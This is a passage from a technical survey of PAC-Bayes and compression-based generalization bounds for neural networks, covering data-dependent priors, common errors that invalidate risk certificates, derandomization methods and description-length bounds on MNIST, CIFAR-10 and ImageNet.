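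One study centred the posterior on the trained weights instead of training it. It found each standard deviation by a sensitivity analysis, adding noise to one weight at a time until the training accuracy fell by a set amount (five percentage points on the artificial data, one on ADULT). It then shrank all the standard deviations together until the network with noise in every weight lost no more than that amount. The resulting certificates were two to three orders of magnitude below the best bounds for a single fixed network, which were far above 100%.

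The sensitivity analysis does not work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that a single weight in such a network often has a negligible effect on accuracy, so testing weights one by one reveals little about how much noise they can tolerate together.

A prior centred at zero does not scale well either. Training starts from random weights, and their distance from zero adds to the KL divergence in the bound. Suppose the starting weights are drawn with a standard deviation of 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations, and the prior's standard deviation is also 0.04. The KL divergence is then about 0.4 nats per weight, or some 180,000 nats for a network with 471,000 weights, before training changes any of them.

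### Centring it at the random initialisation

Dziugaite and Roy avoid this penalty by centring the prior on the random starting weights. This is valid because they draw those weights without looking at the data. The KL divergence then depends only on how far training moved each weight, and they report much better bounds than with a prior centred on zero.

Dziugaite and Roy explain the improvement by symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a layer changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. A zero-centred prior gives all of these the same density, whereas the posterior is concentrated around just one. Random initialisation already favours one arrangement, and training mostly keeps it. In principle, they could keep the symmetric prior and spread the posterior over all the arrangements, which would reduce the KL divergence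 by at most $\ln 600!$, about 3,240 nats, but they judge that calculation intractable.

For their experiment, they turned MNIST into a two-class problem, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers on 55,000 images by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They then minimised the square-root bound over the means, the standard deviations and the prior's scale for another 200,000 steps, and drew 150,000 networks for the final estimate. All their certificates hold with probability 96.5%, since $\delta$ was 0.025 and $\delta'$ was 0.01.

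The smallest certificate was 16.1%, for a network with 471,000 weights. A reader can check it from the published empirical risk of at most 2.8% and KL divergence of 5,144 nats. The logarithmic terms add about 27 nats, so $B$ is 0.094, and inverting the binary KL divergence gives 16.1%. The square-root formula would have given 24.5%. The Gibbs predictor misclassified about 3.4% of test images. For a network with 2.4 million weights, five times as many, the divergence rose only to 8,558 nats and the certificate to 22.3%.

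Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, which no classifier can predict better than chance. It memorised almost all of them, with a training error of 0.7%. When they then minimised the bound, the divergence was 201,131 nats and the bound was 135%, which is vacuous. The divergence therefore distinguished the network that had learned something from the one that had only memorised, although both were the same size and fitted their training data almost perfectly.

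### Paying for the prior's scale

The best prior variance depends on the trained weights, so Langford and Caruana, and later Dziugaite and Roy, fixed a list of variances in advance and accepted a looser bound in order to choose from it. Dziugaite and Roy allow the variances $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and use a union bound, which assigns $6\delta/(\pi^2 j^2)$ of the failure probability $\delta$ to the $j$-th variance. They treat the variance as continuous during training, then round it to a value on the list.

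Selecting the prior variance this way adds $2\ln j + \ln(\pi^2/6)$ nats to the divergence term. For a variance of 0.0025, where $j$ is about 370, this is 12 nats, while the divergence itself is in the thousands. A finite list of $C$ equally weighted candidate priors is even simpler and adds $\ln C$ nats. Even choosing separate scales for 15 layers, each from a list of 100, would add only 69 nats.

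A team can tune the learning rate, the number of training steps and the training formula without adding to the bound's complexity term, as long as they affect only the posterior. Choices that change the prior require a correction, and these include the random seed when the prior's centre is the initialisation. A team that tries fifty seeds and keeps the best certificate has chosen among fifty priors, so it must add $\ln 50$, about 4 nats, to the complexity term. The sampling step needs its own small correction, because each candidate's estimate of the empirical risk can fail separately.

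### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior may depend on data that the team does not use to compute the bound. The team can therefore split its data at random, train the prior's centre on the first part and compute the bound on the second. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes the result as

$$R(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(r_2(Q),\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n_2}}{\delta}}{n_2}\right)$$

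where $P_1$ is the prior learned on the first part, $n_2$ is the number of examples in the second and $r_2(Q)$ is the empirical risk on the second part alone. The posterior may use all the data.

Training the prior on some of the data leaves a smaller sample for the bound. If the team uses half its data this way, each remaining nat of divergence counts twice as much, so the divergence has to fall by more than half for the split to tighten the bound. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) describes this trade-off and reports that data-dependent priors can tighten a bound dramatically.

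In the experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the divergence fell by far more than half. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on all ten MNIST digits. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture. They also trained convolutional networks with 9 to 15 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the best certificate for each kind of prior, with $\delta = 0.025$ and $\delta' = 0.01$.

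| Network and data | Prior's centre | Risk certificate | Test error of the Gibbs predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | random initialisation | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | random initialisation | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | learned on 50% of the data | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | learned on 50% of the data | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | learned on 70% of the data | 16.7% | 14.8% |

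For the fully connected network, learning the prior cut the KL divergence per example from 0.138 to 0.001. It also improved the predictor, because a posterior that starts from good weights can stay close to the prior without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the share of data used to learn the prior from 50% to 70% lowered the 15-layer network's certificate from 19.5% to 16.7%, even though it left only 15,000 images for the bound. People who call PAC-Bayes bounds tight usually mean these certificates with learned priors. García-Pérez and colleagues exclude such priors from their study, objecting that on CIFAR-10 the method amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data.

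When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL term in training with the data-free priors, the convolutional network's test error on MNIST fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but its certificate rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. A user who wants the best certificate may therefore have to accept a network with higher test error. Replacing the Gaussians with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, brought no consistent improvement.

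Two lines of work try to recover the data spent on the prior. One starts from the complaint, in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), that the bound divides only by the number of examples left for the posterior, so it makes no difference to the formula whether the prior came from ten examples or ten million. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) splits the risk of the posterior into two parts:

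$$R(Q) = \big[R(Q) - \gamma R(P_1)\big] + \gamma R(P_1)$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The last term is the risk of the learned prior, and the team can bound it with all the data, because the prior behind $P_1$ was itself data-free. Only the bracket, the excess loss, has to rely on the later data. If $Q$ and $P_1$ make much the same errors, the excess loss varies little from one example to the next, so few examples are enough to estimate it. The usual kl inequality takes no account of this low variance, so the method needs a different inequality for the bracket. The team can repeat the split over several stages, updating the prior each time.

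The other approach trains the prior on the same data as the bound, but under differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example on the prior. The bound then includes an extra term for the remaining dependence. Dziugaite and Roy tried this in 2018 on the fully connected MNIST network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report that the tightest certificate from that work was 21%, for a predictor with a 12% test error, and that the privacy guarantee held only in the limit of infinitely long training. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) instead learns the prior with a private form of SGD and calculates the extra term using max-information, a limit on how strongly the prior can depend on the sample. Its certificates for an MNIST network with 1.2 million weights are tighter than those with a data-free prior. On CIFAR-10, it covers networks with up to 13.2 million weights, and data-free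 priors give vacuous bounds for the larger ones.

### Data-free priors since 2025

Bounds with data-free priors have improved slowly. García-Pérez and colleagues' 31.5% is for a fully connected MNIST network with the same layer width as the one for which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained 31.6%. On CIFAR-10 they certified an error of 73.8% for a network with four layers and 9,946 weights, compared with 90% for random guessing. They call their CIFAR-10 results the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, which can only refer to data-free priors, given the 16.7% in the table. Networks with nine or more layers still give vacuous bounds without a learned prior. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence itself, which grows with the number of weights even when the network makes little use of most of them.

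Part of the divergence comes from differences between weights that do not affect the network's outputs. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights leading into a ReLU by 10 and dividing all those leading out by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a single hidden unit might have an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Under a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1, their distance from the prior mean adds 50 nats to the divergence. Rescaling both weights to 1 reduces this to 1 nat without changing any output.

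Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, search for the rescaling that minimises the KL divergence. The search adds no penalty to the bound, because a rescaled posterior is also a posterior. For Gaussian priors centred at zero, they prove that the best rescaling is unique and that adjusting one unit at a time converges to it. They tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value. The bound fell to about half, as expected since it takes the square root of the divergence, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

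Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the bound stays valid with an even smaller divergence, the one between the two distributions after merging all weight settings that differ only by rescaling, but nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic network. Their convergence proof also does not cover priors centred at the initialisation or learned from data, which have given the tightest certificates so far. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) had already addressed scale invariance alongside a learned prior.

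### Mistakes that void a certificate

An invalid certificate can look exactly like a valid one, but the common mistakes leave traces that a reader can look for.

The most damaging mistake is using a prior that depends on the certification data. This can happen by accident, for example when the prior is centred on a pretrained network whose training data included the certification sample. The signs are a tiny KL divergence together with a very low empirical risk, and often a certificate below the error on fresh test data. The lists of files used for the prior and for the bound should not overlap. If the lists are missing, the team can rerun the whole pipeline, including the prior, with two-class labels replaced by coin tosses. Every predictor then has a true risk of 50%, so a sound pipeline will almost never certify a lower risk. If the prior was trained on the certification labels, the certificate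 will be far below 50%.

Choosing among several priors without adding a term to the bound for the search is more common and usually does less harm. In these cases, the paper reports a search over prior scales or seeds, but its bound contains only the usual $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$. García-Pérez and colleagues searched standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.08, and Rouchouse and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10, but neither paper mentions a correction for the search. Correcting for a list of a thousand values would add 7 nats to the logarithmic term, which would barely change their results. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations of settings would add less than 0.0006 to $B$ when 30,000 examples remain. This correction is valid only if the team could have written down the list in advance. If the team kept inventing new priors in response to earlier certificates,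 it needs fresh data.

A certificate for the surrogate loss is easy to mistake for a certificate on the error rate, since both lie between 0 and 1. For the 13-layer CIFAR-10 network, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues give a certificate of 6.2% for the rescaled cross-entropy and 17.6% for the error. The Gibbs predictor's test error was 15.9%, so reading the 6.2% as a limit on the error rate would put that limit well below the observed rate. The cross-entropy certificate does imply a limit on the error rate, but a very loose one. When a network outputs the wrong label, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its rescaled loss on that example is at least 0.06. Dividing 6.2% by 0.06 gives a limit on the error rate of more than 100%.

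Finally, the team may skip the sampling step and treat an estimate of the empirical risk as its exact value. The write-up then gives no number of sampled networks and no $\delta'$. This makes little difference with 150,000 sampled networks but a large one with 100. In Dziugaite and Roy's example, an average of 2.8% over 100 sampled networks would give an upper limit of 11.7% on the empirical risk, and the certificate would rise from 16% to 30%. Using the training error of the original network, without noise in its weights, is a worse mistake. That error was 0.1%, and inserting it would give a certificate of 9.5%. This certificate would be false because the KL divergence in the formula is for the noisy posterior, whereas the training error is for a different predictor.

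## From a random network to the single network deployed

A risk certificate covers the Gibbs predictor, which draws a new network from the posterior for every input. The same scan could therefore get different diagnoses at different times. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives breast cancer diagnosis as a case where this would erode trust and violate medical protocols. Hardly anybody deploys a Gibbs predictor, and engineers usually want to deploy the network at the centre of the posterior, without noise.

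The certificate does not carry over to that network. Under a Gaussian posterior the centre has probability zero, so its own errors have no effect on the average risk. Leblanc and Germain write down the exact relation. For a fixed network $h$, let $b$ be the error rate of the Gibbs predictor on the inputs that $h$ mislabels, and $a$ its error rate on the inputs that $h$ gets right. Then

$$R(Q) = b\,R(h) + a\,(1-R(h)) \ge b\,R(h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(h) \le \frac{R(Q)}{b}$$

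If the noisy networks err on a fraction $b = 0.8$ of the inputs that the centre mislabels, the centre's risk is at most $1/b = 1.25$ times the Gibbs risk. But the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't rule out a $b$ close to zero, which would make this bound useless. In practice the centre is usually more accurate than the noisy networks around it, but a certificate can't rely on that.

### Deploying the majority vote

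The team can let all the networks in the posterior vote on each input and output the most popular label. For an input $x$ with right label $y$, let $I(x,y)$ be the share of networks, weighted by $Q$, that output a wrong label. If the vote goes wrong, some wrong label has at least as many votes as the right one. The right label then has at most half the votes, so $I(x,y)\ge 1/2$. The average of $I$ over the data distribution is the Gibbs risk, and Markov's inequality gives

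$$R(\text{vote}) \le \Pr\left(I \ge \tfrac12\right) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[I] = 2R(Q)$$

In the notation above, $b$ is at least one half with voting, so the vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. No factor smaller than two works in general. Suppose that for 6% of inputs exactly half of the networks err, and for the rest none do. The Gibbs risk is then 3%, and the vote's risk is 6% if every tie is broken incorrectly.

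Doubling the bound makes an already loose certificate much looser. The 16.7% error bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 becomes 33.4%. In practice, though, a majority vote tends to be more accurate than its average member, because independent errors cancel out.

A second-order bound by Masegosa and colleagues is meant to account for this cancellation. The average of $I^2$ is the probability that two independently drawn networks both err on a new input, and the vote's risk is at most four times that. If, on each input, a tenth of the networks err, the factor-two bound gives 20% and the second-order bound gives 4%. But if the networks all err on the same inputs, the second-order bound is $4R(Q)$, twice the factor-two bound. Networks from a narrow posterior around one trained network are probably closer to the second case.

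Leblanc and Germain compared these bounds on 12 classification tasks, with votes among simple classifiers rather than neural networks. The second-order bound was looser than the factor-two bound on all 12, though training on it usually produced a more accurate vote. They also propose a partition bound, which makes use of uneven voting weights. With three voters of weight 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, no group of voters holds between 50% and 60% of the weight. A wrong vote therefore means that at least 60% of the weight was wrong, and the factor falls from 2 to 1.67. On MNIST, with 200 decision trees as voters, the results were:

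| Bound | Certificate for the vote | Test error of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Factor two | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Second-order | 44.7% | 4.4% |
| Partition | 23.6% | 22.6% |

The partition bound gave the lowest certificate, but its predictor was much worse because the method tightens the bound by shifting weight from minor voters to major ones. It did better on some other tasks, such as SENSOR, where it certified 1.4% for a vote with a test error of 0.4%, while the next best bound gave 15.3%. Leblanc and Germain leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

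Voting also multiplies the computation for each input, and a vote among 100 sampled networks is a different predictor from the vote of the whole posterior. Linear classifiers avoid both problems because the symmetry of the Gaussian makes the vote agree with the central classifier on every input, so the factor-two bound applies to the central classifier. Deep networks generally lack this symmetry.

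### Drawing one network and keeping it

Another option is to draw a single network from the posterior after training and use it for every input. The Gibbs risk alone guarantees little about such a network. If the Gibbs risk is 3%, Markov's inequality implies only that at most one network in ten could have a risk of 30% or more.

A disintegrated bound, or single-draw bound, does much better by changing the proof. Let $Q_S$ be the posterior that a fixed training algorithm outputs on the sample $S$, and consider the quantity

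$$e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(h)\|R(h))}\;\frac{P(h)}{Q_S(h)}$$

When $h$ comes from $Q_S$, averaging multiplies this by $Q_S(h)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the prior. By Maurer's inequality that average is at most $2\sqrt n$. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw of $h$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(h)\,\|\,R(h)\big) \le \frac{\ln\frac{Q_S(h)}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}$$

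Catoni, and separately Blanchard and Fleuret, published bounds of this type in 2007, and Rivasplata and colleagues proved a more general one in 2020.

The only change from the Seeger–Langford bound is that the log-ratio for the drawn network replaces its average, the KL divergence. The log-ratio varies only a little between draws. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same spread, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is 100 nats for a divergence of 5,000. In the earlier example, a log-ratio two standard deviations above average raises the certificate only from 15.4% to 15.7%. The team also does not need to estimate $r(Q)$ from thousands of sampled networks, because it can compute $r(h)$ exactly.

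The log-ratio is harder to train on because it changes with every draw. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and depends only on the two distributions. For Gaussians of equal spread, the version the paper uses on neural networks is exactly twice the KL divergence. In the worked example this gives a certificate of 23.4%, so the new bound is clearly looser in theory.

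The Rényi version did better in some experiments. On one task, with a prior learned from separate data and test errors of around 0.8%, it gave an error certificate of 1.1%, compared with 25.4% for Rivasplata and colleagues' bound. With a smaller learning rate, the certificate from Rivasplata and colleagues' bound fell to 1.9%. Most of the difference therefore came from how well training handled the noisy log-ratio, and a team that trains carefully may not need the Rényi version.

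The single-draw guarantee holds only for the posterior of one algorithm fixed in advance, whereas the ordinary guarantee holds for all posteriors at once. A team that picks the best of a hundred trained posteriors, or the best of a hundred drawn networks, must divide $\delta$ by a hundred, which adds only 4.6 nats in the log-ratio bound. The deployed network also keeps the noise from its draw, so it may be less accurate than the network at the posterior's centre, which the bound does not cover.

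### Showing that the noise does not change the label

To certify the centre itself, the team can try to prove that the noise in the weights hardly affects its outputs. The margin on an input is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. A positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose the noise never moves any score by more than $\gamma/4$, so that no margin moves by more than $\gamma/2$. The argument then has three steps:

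1. If the centre errs on a new input, every noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ there.
2. The PAC-Bayes bound limits how often that happens, given how often it happens on the sample.
3. If a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a sample picture, the centre has a margin of at most $\gamma$ on it.

The centre's risk is therefore at most the fraction of sample pictures on which its margin is no more than $\gamma$, plus the usual complexity term, and randomness appears only in the proof.

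The hard part is showing that the noise moves the scores so little on every possible input. Neyshabur and colleagues did this in 2018 with spectral norms. The spectral norm $\|W\|$ of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. Suppose a ReLU network without bias terms has $d$ layers, and we add a noise matrix $U_i$ to layer $i$. The signal reaching that layer is at most $\|x\|$ times the norms of the earlier layers, the noise multiplies it by at most $\|U_i\|$, and the later layers stretch the resulting error by at most their own norms. Adding up the layers gives

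$$\text{change in the output} \;\le\; e\,\|x\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{d}\|W_j\|\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|U_i\|}{\|W_i\|}$$

The factor $e$ allows for noise in the other layers, provided that each $\|U_i\|$ is at most $\|W_i\|/d$.

The product of norms makes the bound useless for deep networks. The noise the proof allows is proportional to $\gamma$ divided by this product, and the KL divergence grows with the inverse square of the noise. With ten layers of norm 3, the product is 59,049, which multiplies the divergence by about 3.5 billion. It is very unlikely that every layer would stretch a real image by the maximum amount, but the proof has to cover that case.

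Measurements on trained networks confirm that norm-based bounds are loose. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues that doesn't use PAC-Bayes. The bound was about 310 million percent for a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5%, and $3.8\times10^{21}$ percent for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the norms during training. A verifier that checks a whole set of weights directly could in principle avoid the worst-case formula.

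### Certifying a simpler network and counting disagreements

Bazinet and colleagues' own method leaves the deployed network alone and certifies a second one, the surrogate, which is simple enough to have a good bound. Whenever the deployed network $f$ errs, either the surrogate $h$ errs too or the two disagree. So

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr\big(f(x) \ne h(x)\big)$$

The team can estimate the disagreement rate without labels by running both networks on new inputs and counting how often their outputs differ. The number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, which gives an upper bound on the true rate at any chosen confidence level. The inputs must be i.i.d. from the same distribution as the labelled data, and in the basic version the team must not train either network on them. The method needs no assumption about the architecture or training of $f$. The surrogate can also be a Gibbs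 predictor, in which case the team averages the disagreement over sampled networks.

The experiments used the two image networks above. After the validation data was removed, 20% of the remaining training data was set aside to count disagreements. All the certificates hold with probability 99%.

| Surrogate | Certificate on MNIST | Certificate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
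| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes Gibbs predictor | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on a chosen part of the data (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| *Test error of the deployed network* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

The best surrogate is an ordinary network trained on a random subset of the labelled examples. The team certifies it by testing it on the remaining examples, without using PAC-Bayes.

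With a PAC-Bayes surrogate, the CIFAR-10 certificate was 14.0% for the surrogate and 28.1% for the deployed network, even though the deployed network is much more accurate. The inequality adds every disagreement to the surrogate's risk, including those where the deployed network $f$ is right and the surrogate $h$ is wrong. If $f$ is the better network, the disagreement rate is at least $R(h)-R(f)$, so the certified bound cannot be lower than $2R(h)-R(f)$. With test errors of 11.3% for the surrogate and 5.8% for the deployed network, this minimum is about 16.8%, however much data the team collects. A tight certificate therefore needs a surrogate almost as accurate as the deployed network, and a team that had one might deploy it instead.

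Bazinet and colleagues also applied the method to two older language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogates to imitate the deployed model on the unlabelled reviews. The surrogate therefore depends on those reviews, so the bound has to hold for all possible surrogates at once, and the surrogate's complexity counts twice. The loss cannot exceed 0.18. The certificate was 0.059 for DistilBERT, which had a test loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, which had a test loss of 0.010.

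The disagreement rate is useful on its own when a team replaces one network with another, as engineers often do when they store weights with fewer bits to make a model faster and smaller. For 4-bit versions of both language models, the best limits on the change in risk were about two percentage points. A team that already had a certificate for the original model could add about two points to its risk limit to cover the compressed one.

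### A bound for any trained network, and why it fails

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports certificates for 30 unaltered networks with up to 645 million weights, trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. The method divides the input space into 200 regions and computes a penalty from the number of training images in each. The certificate is the training error plus this penalty. It is not a PAC-Bayes bound, because the method has no prior, posterior or KL divergence.

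For a given way of drawing the regions, the penalty is the same for every network. It is 36.7 percentage points with random regions in pixel space and 26.5 with regions fitted to the ImageNet validation images. The ranking of networks by certificate therefore depends only on their training error. With the random regions, a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3% got a lower certificate (40.1%) than a RegNet with a test error of 11.8% (42.2%).

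A more serious problem is that the theorem cannot be true as stated, because it allows the network to depend on the training data in any way. It would certify, with 95% confidence, a risk of at most 36.7% for a network that has memorised the training pictures and mislabels everything else, when the true risk is close to 100%. The mistake is in the step that fixes the trained network and then treats the sample as a fresh draw from the data distribution, which is valid only for a network chosen without looking at the sample. The reported certificates are therefore not guarantees, although they all lie above the measured test errors.

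Even taken at face value, the method gives weak bounds on smaller data sets. When Bazinet and colleagues applied it to their own networks, it gave upper bounds on the error rate of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing errs 90% of the time.

A valid bound for a trained network must either include a term that accounts for how the network was selected or use data that played no part in selecting it. One such term is the length of a code for the network's weights. The code gives a single network positive prior probability, so the bound does not require adding noise to the weights.

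| Remedy | What it certifies | Extra data | Tightness so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | the vote of the whole posterior | none | twice the Gibbs certificate; refinements untested on deep networks by Leblanc and Germain |
| Single draw | one network drawn from the posterior | none, but the tight results use part of the data for the prior | 1.1% at a test error near 0.8% (Viallard and colleagues) |
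| Margins and spectral norms | the trained network itself | none | a related norm-based bound exceeded 100 million percent on MNIST |
| Surrogate plus disagreement | any network | unlabelled inputs kept out of training | with a PAC-Bayes surrogate, 4.8% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10, at test errors of 0.5% and 5.8% |
| Than and Phan's partition bound | nothing, since the proof fails | none | 30% to 56% on ImageNet, but not valid |

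## Certifying a large network by the length of its description

With a data-free prior, adding noise to the weights stops giving useful bounds as networks grow, because every weight adds a term to the KL divergence. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) ran Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method on harder image sets. The certified upper bound on the error was 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as random guessing, and 100% on CIFAR-100.

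The problem is worse for language models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of its training data, has about eight million documents. A divergence of only 0.1 nats per weight would be about 1.5 nats per document, and the square-root bound would then add 88% of the loss's range. The sampling step also requires a lot of computation, because every network drawn from the posterior has to process the data again.

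The alternative is to leave out the noise and write the trained network down as a string of bits. The complexity term then depends on the length of that string, not on the number of weights.

### Code lengths as a prior

Before seeing the data, the team fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to each network it can describe. The code must be prefix-free, which means that no network's string is the beginning of another's. If $\ell(h)$ is the number of bits in the string for network $h$, the prior is

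$$P(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

These probabilities add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the probability that the tosses begin with a particular string of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. In a prefix-free code, the tosses can begin with at most one network's string, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

The posterior puts all its probability on the trained network. Its KL divergence from the prior is then $\ln(1/P(h))$, which gives

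$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ell(h)\,\ln 2$$

Each bit of description adds 0.69 nats to the bound's complexity term. The certificate covers one fixed network, so the team doesn't need to use a Gibbs predictor or sample networks. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) state the result in this form in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, though they note that a simple union bound also gives it.

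Ordinary compression programs produce files that are not prefix-free, so the description must also record where the file ends. For a file of 8,192 bits (one kilobyte), Zhou and colleagues' method adds 72 bits, because it allows for any length up to $2^{72}$. Lotfi and colleagues add twice the base-2 logarithm of the length, which is 26 bits here. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias delta code, a compact way of writing whole numbers, which adds 20 bits. The difference matters only for very short descriptions.

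Many of these papers define the prior through Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the network. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the length of any file that encodes the network gives an upper limit on it. A certificate computed from the file's length is therefore valid, and a better compression method can only tighten it.

The description must be very short for the certificate to be useful. With 60,000 pictures, an empirical risk of 3% and $\delta = 0.05$, a network described in one kilobyte gets a certificate of 16.6%, and one described in ten kilobytes gets 67%. To certify 10%, the description must fit into about 390 bytes, whereas a million 32-bit weights take up four megabytes.

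### Writing a network down in a few thousand bits

Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the architecture, the code and a random seed. The seed generates the starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $A$ with one row for each of the network's $D$ weights and only $d$ columns.
2. Train $d$ numbers $w$ instead of the $D$ weights, setting $\theta = \theta_0 + Aw$. Anyone with the seed can regenerate $\theta_0$ and $A$, so the description needs to contain only $w$.
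3. Round each entry of $w$ to one of $L$ levels and continue training, so that both the entries and the levels adapt to the rounding. This is quantisation. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the gradient calculation treats it as if it had not happened.
4. Compress the rounded entries with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common levels than on rare ones.
5. Add the bits for the levels themselves, for their frequencies, and for every setting chosen after seeing the data.

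The team then measures the empirical risk of the rounded network and puts it into the bound together with the total length.

The second step restricts training to a random $d$-dimensional subspace of the weight space. This works because networks can often fit real data with far fewer degrees of freedom than they have weights. If $A$ were a plain random matrix, it would be unmanageably large, with 1.75 billion entries for 500,000 weights and $d = 3{,}500$. Lotfi and colleagues instead build $A$ from much smaller random matrices and report no loss of accuracy.

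If $H$ is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits, steps 3 and 4 produce at most

$$\lceil dH \rceil + 2 + L\,(16 + \lceil \log_2 d\rceil)$$

bits. The first part covers the entries and the last part covers the levels, at 16 bits each, with their frequencies. For MNIST the best settings were $d = 1{,}000$ and $L = 7$. Seven levels have an entropy of at most 2.81 bits, so the formula gives no more than 2,992 bits. The reported total is 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,100 bits.

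Choosing settings from a list fixed in advance again adds very little to the description length. Lotfi and colleagues searched over up to four learning rates, 18 values of $d$, five numbers of levels and two ways of initialising the levels. That makes at most 720 combinations, so ten bits are enough to record the chosen one. The architecture adds nothing as long as nobody chose it using the certification data. This condition is hard to meet strictly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because researchers have developed architectures on those data sets for years.

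### Image networks

Zhou and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They started from MobileNet, a network designed for phones, set 67% of its weights to zero and rounded the rest. The result took up 452 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). They then added noise to the remaining weights, which reduced the effective size to 350 KiB because a noisy posterior specifies the weights less precisely.

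The certified upper bound on the error rate was 96.5%. A reader can check it from the size, about 1.55 nats per picture, and the training error of 35%. The pruned network mislabelled 40% of validation pictures. For top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the network's five best guesses all miss the right label, the bound was 89% and the training error was 13%.

Zhou and colleagues call these bounds far from tight. Their target for a useful bound is a network with a training error of 10% and a test error of 30%, compressed to 30 KiB, which would have a certificate of about 32%.

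In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues came close to that size with a 46-kilobyte ImageNet network, but its accuracy was not close. Their certificates with data-free priors hold with 95% confidence. Inverting the bound gives the approximate training error from the certificate and the description length.

| Data | Description | Certificate | Weight-noise certificate | Implied training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
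| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 46.5% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, starting from ImageNet weights | 1.0 KB | 35.1% | 54.2% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 46 KB | 93.5% | – | 73% |

Coding gives lower error bounds than weight noise on every data set where both bounds are available. Its 58.2% bound on CIFAR-10 is also well below the 73.8% that García-Pérez and colleagues obtained with weight noise three years later. But the certified networks are poor classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network mislabels about a third of its training pictures, while Bazinet and colleagues' ordinary ResNet18 had a test error of 5.8%. The ImageNet bound is three percentage points lower than Zhou and colleagues' because the network's description is much shorter, even though the network makes twice as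 many errors on its training data.

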